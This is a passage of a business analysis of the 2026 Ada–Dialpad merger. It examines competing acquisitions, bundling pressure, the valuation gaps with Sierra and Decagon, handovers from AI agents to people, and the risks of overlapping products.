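Boost.ai's buyer, Automation Anywhere, makes software that carries out tasks across a business's systems, but it had no good way to talk to customers. Boost.ai makes chat and voice agents for regulated industries, in more than 36 languages. Dina (2026), in *‘The AI agent wars are about to become the AI execution wars’*, gives Automation Anywhere's example of a bank customer who reports a lost card. Boost.ai's agent takes the call, then Automation Anywhere's software blocks the card, orders a new one, texts the customer and keeps a record for auditors. Automation Anywhere advertises that Boost.ai resolves over 90 percent of requests. Ada's average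 is 52 percent, but the two figures probably aren't comparable.

Five9 is the buyer most like Dialpad, because it also sells contact-centre software. News of its agreement to buy Level AI, whose software analyses customer conversations, appeared on 6 November, two days after Ada confirmed its merger. The Agile Brand Guide's *Five9 to Acquire Level AI, Advancing AI-Powered CX Platform* (2026) says the deal is meant to give customers "more choice in how they adopt AI", which reveals little about what Five9 was missing.

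### Why owners of records and phone systems want an AI agent

An agent's usefulness is limited by the systems it can reach, and an independent vendor's agent has to be connected to each customer's order, payment and other systems. Dott, for example, built 25 automations for its Ada agent. A company that already stores a customer's records can skip much of this work and has usually passed the customer's security checks.

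The owner of the phone system has a different advantage, because its software receives every call first. The owner can send the call to an AI agent or a person, and give the person a transcript if the agent fails. Like Dialpad, it may also have years of past calls to search.

Both kinds of company can also lose income because of another vendor's agent if they charge per employee. Suppose a retailer has 100 support staff who each handle 6,000 conversations a year, and it pays its software supplier US$100 a month per person, or US$120,000 a year. An AI agent then resolves 40 percent of the 600,000 conversations, and the retailer cuts its support staff to 60.

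The supplier's income from staff falls to US$72,000. At Fin's list price of US$0.99 per resolution, the agent brings in about US$238,000. If the supplier also owns the agent, its total income from this customer rises to US$310,000, more than two and a half times what it was before, but if another company owns the agent, the supplier loses 40 percent of that earlier income. These numbers are invented, apart from Fin's price, and running an agent costs more than running ordinary software. But the difference is large enough to explain why established software companies would rather buy an agent than let a competitor sell one to their customers.

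A large company could build its own agent, as Salesforce did. But Salesforce's purchases of Fin and Cresta suggest that it thought building the missing parts would take too long. It also had plenty of money to spend. In October it agreed to pay US$5.7 billion for Braze, whose software sends marketing messages. That brought the three deals to about US$12 billion in less than five months.

### How a bundle puts pressure on independent vendors

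A company that sells several products can offer them together for less than they would cost separately. Suppose the lamp shop has grown to 200,000 conversations a year and pays an independent vendor US$100,000 for its agent. When the shop renews its customer-records contract, the supplier of that service offers to add an agent for US$30,000. The supplier can afford the low price because the agent helps it keep the rest of the contract, whereas the independent vendor has no other product on which to make the money back.

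The US$70,000 saving is small compared with the cost of human staff. If each conversation that reaches a person costs the shop US$10, the saving disappears once the cheaper agent resolves 7,000 fewer conversations, or 3.5 percent of the total. An independent vendor whose agent resolves 60 percent of conversations is therefore a better choice than a bundled agent that resolves 55 percent.

The shop may struggle to find this out, because vendors' advertised rates aren't comparable and a five-point gap is easy to miss without testing both agents on the same kinds of request. Many businesses won't run that test, because the bundled agent needs no new supplier, contract or security review. A manager who finds it good enough may never test another. For an independent vendor, losing the chance to compete may be worse than having to cut its price.

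It isn't clear how many sales independent vendors have lost to bundles. Sierra's ARR doubled between May and October 2026, when Salesforce was already selling Agentforce to many of the same kinds of company, so bundles haven't shut independents out. But Sierra's customers handle millions of conversations, so a slightly better agent is worth a lot of money to them and a proper test is worth the trouble. Independents probably lose more sales to bundles among mid-sized customers.

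### Yellow.ai, the nearest to Ada in size

Yellow.ai is the closest match for Ada in the table. Like Ada, it dates from 2016, and it sells AI agents to more than 650 businesses. It plans to list on the Nasdaq by merging with Bluerock Acquisition Corp, a SPAC (a shell company that raises money from investors and then looks for a private business to merge with). Dina (2026) reports in *Yellow.ai’s SPAC plan* that the combined company would be worth about US$550 million, including more than US$200 million that it expects to raise.

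Without that new money, Yellow.ai's business is worth at most US$350 million, less than Ada's US$429 million. The new money is also uncertain, because Bluerock's shareholders had not yet voted when the companies announced the plan in August, and SPAC investors can usually take their money back instead of joining the merged company.

Yellow.ai plans to spend much of the proceeds on buying outsourcing firms, which run contact centres for other businesses, and then automate their work. Yellow.ai would own the customer service contracts and could choose its own software, so it would not have to sell against a bundle. It would also take on thousands of staff and the low profit margins typical of outsourcing.

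Comparing Ada with Yellow.ai casts some doubt on the US$141 million estimate of Ada's revenue. Yellow.ai's US$350 million valuation is about ten times its 2025 revenue of US$34 million. At the same multiple, Ada's value of US$429 million would imply revenue of about US$42 million, less than a third of the estimate. SPAC deals like Yellow.ai's often use generous valuations, so Ada's revenue could easily be higher than US$42 million. Still, it would be odd for Ada to have four times Yellow.ai's revenue and be worth only about 23% more.

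Counts of conversations don't help settle the matter. Yellow.ai claims 16 billion a year, while Ada had handled fewer than 1 billion in total by March 2026. At that volume, Yellow.ai would be earning about a fifth of a US cent per conversation, compared with Ada's list price of 55 cents, so the two companies must be counting very different things.

### Why were the leaders worth so much more?

The gap in value between two companies can be split into a gap in revenue and a gap in what investors pay for each dollar of revenue:

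value gap = revenue gap × multiple gap

The table below uses the US$141 million estimate for Ada, Decagon's revenue in July 2026 and Yellow.ai's full US$550 million.

| Compared with Ada | Value | Revenue | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 70 times | 2.8 times | 25 times |
| Decagon | 10 times | 0.7 times | 15 times |
| Yellow.ai | 1.3 times | 0.24 times | 5 times |

Revenue explains a small part of Sierra's lead over Ada in valuation and none of Decagon's, since Decagon seems to have had less revenue than Ada. If Ada's revenue was really US$50 million, the revenue gap with Sierra grows to 8 times, and the gap in what investors paid per dollar of revenue shrinks to about 9 times.

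Faster growth explains some of that gap. Ada's revenue a little more than doubled in the year to March 2026. Sierra's ARR roughly quadrupled between November 2025 and October 2026, and Decagon's revenue almost tripled in nine months. If Sierra quadrupled its revenue each year for two more years and Ada doubled its own, Sierra's revenue would grow 16-fold and Ada's fourfold. Investors who expected this, and who thought both companies would then be worth the same multiple of revenue, should pay four times as much for a dollar of Sierra's revenue today. That leaves a sixfold gap on the higher estimate of Ada's revenue, and roughly a twofold gap if Ada's revenue was US$50 million. The figures support growth better than any other explanation, but how much of the gap it explains depends on Ada's revenue, which is the least certain of these numbers.

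Large customers probably matter too. They have more conversations to automate, and a vendor can sell them more each year without finding new customers. Sierra has published how many of its customers are very large, but Ada has reported only "exponential growth" in the number paying more than US$1 million, so the two can't be compared directly. Ada's average revenue per customer would be about US$400,000 on the higher revenue estimate and US$140,000 on the lower one. Sierra has "hundreds" of customers. If that means 400, they pay an average of about US$1 million each.

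An early start evidently didn't prevent a high price. Fin is five years older than Ada and sold for more than eight times Ada's value, and Cresta, founded around 2017, fetched about six times Ada's value. Founding dates do fit the pattern for four other companies, since Sierra and Decagon started in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, while Ada and Yellow.ai had to replace their scripted chatbots. But the two young companies are a biased sample, because startups from 2023 that failed or stayed small don't appear in a list of large funding rounds.

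Sierra had raised US$1.58 billion before the November round, according to Sacra, and Decagon has raised more than US$400 million. Ada had raised US$200 million by 2021 and has announced no round since. Such funding pays for engineers who set up agents at each customer, and for sales teams that may spend a year winning one bank. However, investors give more money to companies that are already growing quickly, so Sierra's funding is partly a result of its success. Fin sold for US$3.6 billion despite having raised only a little more than Ada.

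Some of the gap also comes from comparing different kinds of price. Sierra's US$30 billion valuation and Ada's US$1.2 billion valuation in 2021 were both based on the price of a small stake, about 6 percent in Sierra's case. Salesforce had to pay for all of Fin, so that price is a better guide to what a whole company in this market can sell for. Ada's value was one-eighth of Fin's, compared with one-seventieth of Sierra's.

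## Why combine the two companies, and what could go wrong?

Dialpad has phone lines, the software that human staff see on their screens, and years of call records. Ada has AI agents working for large businesses. Together they could improve the handover from an AI agent to a person, when customers often have to repeat themselves. But the merger also looks defensive, because Ada's competitors had much more money and Dialpad's growth had slowed sharply.

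### From chat to phone to a person

Suppose the broken lamp cost US$400, so the shop's AI agent needs a human's approval to refund it. The shop uses Ada's agents with another company's phone system.

The customer starts in the web chat and gives the agent her order number and email address. The agent explains that a person has to approve the refund, but the queue is long, so she closes the window and phones. The phone system receives only her phone number, which isn't linked to the email address she gave in the chat. It passes her to an Ada voice agent, which asks for the order number again, can't approve the refund either, and transfers her to an employee.

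Little information travels with a call between two systems, because it usually has to fit into short text fields attached to the call. Microsoft, which also sells contact-centre software, used to allow 128 characters, or about 20 words. In 2025 it added room for five more fields of up to 256 characters each. According to Ada's set-up guide, *Contact center integration*, an Ada agent can send a written summary through Twilio, but Zendesk's phone product accepts only a ticket number, which staff can use to open the ticket and read what the agent wrote. If the shop has done only the basic set-up, the employee sees a phone number and asks for the order number a third time.

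Information also gets lost in the other direction. After a transfer to Aircall, Amazon Connect or Twilio, Ada's record doesn't show whether anyone answered. With Five9 or Genesys, it shows whether the call connected and how long the customer waited. Neither record shows that the employee approved the refund, or why. The shop would need to know that to decide whether its agent could safely approve larger refunds.

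With a shared system, one customer record could hold her email address, phone number, order and chat. The voice agent would check her identity and ask if she was calling about the lamp. The employee would see the chat and the reason for the transfer, and could approve the refund straight away. Dialpad already promotes something like this for its own agents, which Randall describes as sharing "conversational context" with human staff, and the merger could extend it to Ada's agents.

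The savings could be considerable. On average, 28 of every 100 Ada conversations reach a human, so a shop with 100,000 conversations a year would have 28,000 handovers. If a shared record saves two minutes on each, and an employee's time costs US$1 a minute, the shop saves US$56,000 a year. That is about what 100,000 conversations with the AI agent cost at Ada's list price. The two minutes and the US$1 are assumptions. Handovers will probably remain common, since surveys cited by Scott suggest that many consumers still prefer talking to a person.

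The merger won't deliver this until engineers build the shared record, and only businesses that use both companies' products will benefit. A shop can also get much of the saving without a merger by connecting its existing systems properly. *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration* (Knight, 2026) reports that few do. The article features an executive from Talkdesk, which sells contact-centre software and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

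### What phone lines would do for Ada

In March 2026, before the merger, Ada reported that annual recurring revenue from its voice agents had risen twelvefold. It named three customers: the genealogy company Ancestry, the financial technology company Branch and the Caribbean phone operator Digicel.

Ada didn't disclose the starting figure for voice, but its other numbers put a loose limit on it. If ARR from all its AI agents was 100 at the start of the year, 108 percent growth took it to 208. If voice started at 1, it grew to 12, or about 6 percent of the new total. If it started at 5, it grew to 60, or 29 percent. It can't have started much above 9.8 unless ARR from the other agents shrank. Voice could therefore be anything from a tiny share of Ada's agent ARR to about 57 percent of it, assuming both growth rates cover the same year.

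Ada's voice product was also less mature than its chat product. Playbooks reached voice agents only in February 2026. At the time, Ada was still working on how playbooks performed in calls and advised customers to ask when to start using them.

Dialpad could make Ada's voice agents easier to install. Ada's calls run over Twilio, and a business that uses Five9 must ask Five9 to build a connection, which takes three to six weeks; NICE, another large contact-centre vendor, takes about six. A Dialpad customer could in principle skip that wait. Handling more of each call in-house might also reduce both cost and delay. In *New SIP Integrations for Zendesk Talk, Gladly, and Cisco CUBE*, Ada gave both as reasons for connecting more directly to Zendesk, Gladly and Cisco.

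Other companies have also combined digital support with phone calls. Zendesk, for example, bought Local Measure, whose contact-centre software works closely with Amazon Connect (Kirkpatrick, 2025, *Is Zendesk’s AI Voice Expansion Enough to Disrupt the Contact Center Market?*). In voice, Ada competes with Genesys, NICE and Five9, which already route large companies' calls and have relationships with their software buyers, according to Sacra's *Ada Targets Contact Center Budgets*.

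Dialpad gives Ada its own phone system, but Dialpad is less prominent than some rivals. It received only an honourable mention in the research firm Gartner's 2025 ranking of contact-centre vendors. Another research firm, Aragon, named Dialpad a leader in 2026, but in a ranking for small and mid-sized businesses, whereas Ada now sells mainly to large ones.

This mismatch gives each company new customers to approach, but selling to them may be difficult. A bank that runs its contact centre on Genesys is unlikely to replace the whole system just to improve handovers from its AI agent. Dialpad's smaller customers could adopt Ada's agents without changing phone systems, but many may lack the staff to maintain the agents.

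Few businesses seem to have used both products before the merger. Dialpad did not appear in Ada's set-up guide or its longer list of partners, *Integrations*, though Ada offers to connect its voice agents to any contact-centre system. The merged company may have plenty of room to sell Ada's products to Dialpad's customers and vice versa, but there is little evidence yet that those customers want both.

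### The defensive reading

Ada and Dialpad may have merged mainly because continuing alone looked worse. Ada had announced no funding round since 2021, while Sierra and Decagon had raised far more. Larger vendors were also selling complete packages. Salesforce, for example, markets its own contact centre as a way to avoid "expensive, time-consuming integrations", the same advantage Ada and Dialpad hope to offer.

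Dialpad's growth had also slowed. In April 2026 it reported that its ARR had passed US$350 million, up from US$300 million in October 2024. That is growth of about 11 percent a year, compared with a little over 30 percent before. Even if ARR was just short of US$400 million, growth was only about 21 percent a year. Dialpad's 2021 valuation of US$2.2 billion is roughly six times its ARR, which looks hard to justify now.

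Ada's owners are exchanging shares in a company that has just doubled its revenue for shares in one growing much more slowly. They may think Dialpad's customers will help Ada grow even faster, or they may doubt that Ada could keep growing on its own. The low price fits the second explanation better.

Ada could have pursued some of the same benefits through partnerships. *Medallia & Ada Announce Strategic Partnership* describes one it already had, meant to let AI agents act on Medallia's analysis of customers' experiences. A merger gives the two companies more control over a shared product and lets them cut duplicate costs, but an all-share deal brings in no cash. The combined company will still have far less money than Sierra unless it finds new investors.

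| Evidence | What would support the companies' case | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cooperation | Many shared customers or a joint product | Ada's guides did not list Dialpad |
| Other offers | Ada turned down funding or a higher bid | Undisclosed |
| New money | Investors added cash to fund expansion | The reported terms mention only shares |
| Product plans | Release dates for a shared customer record | Murchison expects faster joint development |
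| Staffing | More engineers working on the joint product | No plans reported |

So far, the evidence suggests that defensive motives best explain the deal's timing and price. A defensive merger can still produce a better product, and Murchison may well be right that the companies can build one faster together.

### Two sets of AI agents

Both companies sell agents that talk with customers by phone and in writing. The table compares the main features each has described.

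| Feature | Ada | Dialpad |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Voice, messaging, social media and email | Voice, chat, SMS, WhatsApp and others |
| Building an agent | Playbooks with written steps | Agent Studio, where staff describe what they want |
| Finding tasks to automate | Partners such as Lang.ai analyse past requests | Skill Mining searches past conversations |
| Testing | Testing at Scale simulates many customer requests | Proving Ground tests the agent and estimates its financial return |
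| Safety | Models check replies before the agent sends them | Guardian monitors live conversations |
| Handover to staff | Into the contact centre a business already uses | Within Dialpad's own software |
| Published use | More than 550 agents | No total given |

Ada launched Testing at Scale in early 2026, and Dialpad announced Proving Ground in March, so the two companies were building very similar tools at almost the same time. Both also use the name "Playbooks," but Dialpad's AI Playbooks guide human employees during calls, while Ada's Playbooks are instructions for AI agents.

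The combined company could keep only Ada's agents. That would disrupt relatively few customers, because Dialpad did not open its agent platform to selected businesses until October 2025. But those customers would have to rebuild and retest their agents, and they might lose some of the benefits of having the agent and the phone system in one product. One of them, the healthcare company HOPCo, told Dialpad that it had deployed the agents across its whole business.

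Keeping only Dialpad's agents would create much more work for customers. If rebuilding and testing each of Ada's 550 agents took 30 working days, which is a guess, the total would be 16,500 working days, or a full year's work for about 75 people. Many customers would use the occasion to try a competitor.

If the company kept both products, no customer would be forced to switch. Ada's product could serve large businesses, and Dialpad's could serve smaller ones that mostly need phone calls answered. But the company would have to pay two engineering teams to solve the same problems, and new customers would worry that it might later drop the product they chose.

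Merging the products would probably give the best result in the long run, for example by combining Ada's Reasoning Engine and Playbooks with Dialpad's speech recognition and phone network. But customers would have to check that their workflows still behave the same way. A refund rule that works in the old engine may fail in the new one, and a retailer might not notice until it has paid refunds it shouldn't have. Some of Ada's customers have already moved from scripted chatbots to AI agents, and then from free-form to step-by-step Playbooks, so they may have little patience for another change.

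Murchison has talked of a joint roadmap, which suggests that the companies intend to merge at least parts of their products. When Dialpad signed its deal with Rime in September, it still seemed to be planning around its own voice agents, though the combined company could also use Rime's voices for Ada's agents.

Analysts have worried about this kind of overlap before. When Clari and Salesloft, which both make software for sales teams, announced a merger in 2025, Forrester's *Clari-Salesloft Merger* said the companies' product plans raised "more questions than answers". It called the deal high-risk and high-reward, and said managing it would take exceptional leadership.

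### Would Ada still work with Dialpad's competitors?

Ada's voice agents connect to contact-centre and phone systems from Genesys, NICE, Five9, Cisco, Amazon, Aircall and others, many of which compete with Dialpad. The overlap with Aircall is especially awkward because Aircall, like Dialpad, sells business phone systems, and Ada has marketed a joint service with it. That service promises to give staff "full call context" when a voice agent hands over a call.

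Ada's existing customers will probably stay at first. An airline that uses Genesys can keep using its Ada agent without changing anything, and moving to another vendor would mean rebuilding its workflows. Ada also usually sells conversations at least a year in advance. The greater risk comes at renewal, when the airline will want to know if new features will reach Genesys as quickly as Dialpad. It may also worry that Dialpad's salespeople will use Ada to try to replace its phone system.

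The combined company has a strong financial reason to keep supporting other systems. Dialpad was missing from Ada's lists, so nearly all of Ada's revenue probably comes from businesses that use something else. Cutting them off would destroy most of what Ada brings to the merger. Favouring Dialpad gradually would be more tempting, for example by releasing the shared customer record on Dialpad first and giving everyone else a simpler version later.

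Competitors could also make Ada's voice agents harder to set up. In its set-up guide, Ada tells customers to ask Five9 or NICE to build part of the connection, so these customers depend on a company that competes with Dialpad. Either company could give such requests low priority or charge more for them. Customers of Amazon Connect and Twilio can set up much more of the connection themselves, so it would be harder to obstruct.

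This risk existed before the merger, because phone vendors were already adding their own AI. Five9, for example, is buying Level AI. If Five9 succeeds in selling its own agents, it will have less reason to help Ada, whether or not Ada belongs to Dialpad. For Ada, having its own phone system is partly insurance against that.

Salesforce faced the same question with Cresta and publicly promised to keep supporting the systems that Cresta's customers use today, as Dina reports. It didn't say how long the support will last, whether it covers systems that customers adopt later, or whether every system will get new features at the same time. But a worried customer can ask to have the promise written into its contract.

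BetaKit's report mentions no similar promise from Ada or Dialpad. Dialpad (2025) described its AI agent platform as having a "vendor-neutral foundation", but it said this a year before the merger and meant that the platform connects to the tools a business already uses. A commitment to support the main competing phone systems for several years, with the same features, would reassure Ada's customers much more. It would also weaken Dialpad's sales pitch, because customers would have less reason to switch to its phone system.

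### Reactions

BetaKit quotes only one outside reaction, praise from Allen Lau, whose firm invested early in Ada and will presumably own part of the combined company. Murchison's optimism about product development calls for similar caution, since he negotiated the deal as Ada's chief executive and has to persuade customers and staff to stay.

BetaKit quotes no current customers, industry analysts or employees. Some had commented on the products before the merger, mostly in the companies' own publicity. In Dialpad's 2025 release, Robin Gareiss, who runs the research firm Metrigy, stressed how much good service depends on AI agents and human staff working together. That supports the case for combining the two kinds of software, though not necessarily these two companies. In Ada's March 2026 release, Brian Gilman, who runs customer support at Branch, praised Ada's voice agents for making phone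 support faster and more accurate. He was commenting before the merger, so he had no reason to consider how a phone company owning a large part of the business might affect it.

Employees who own Ada shares need the combined company to do well before they can sell at a good price, but some may lose their jobs before then.
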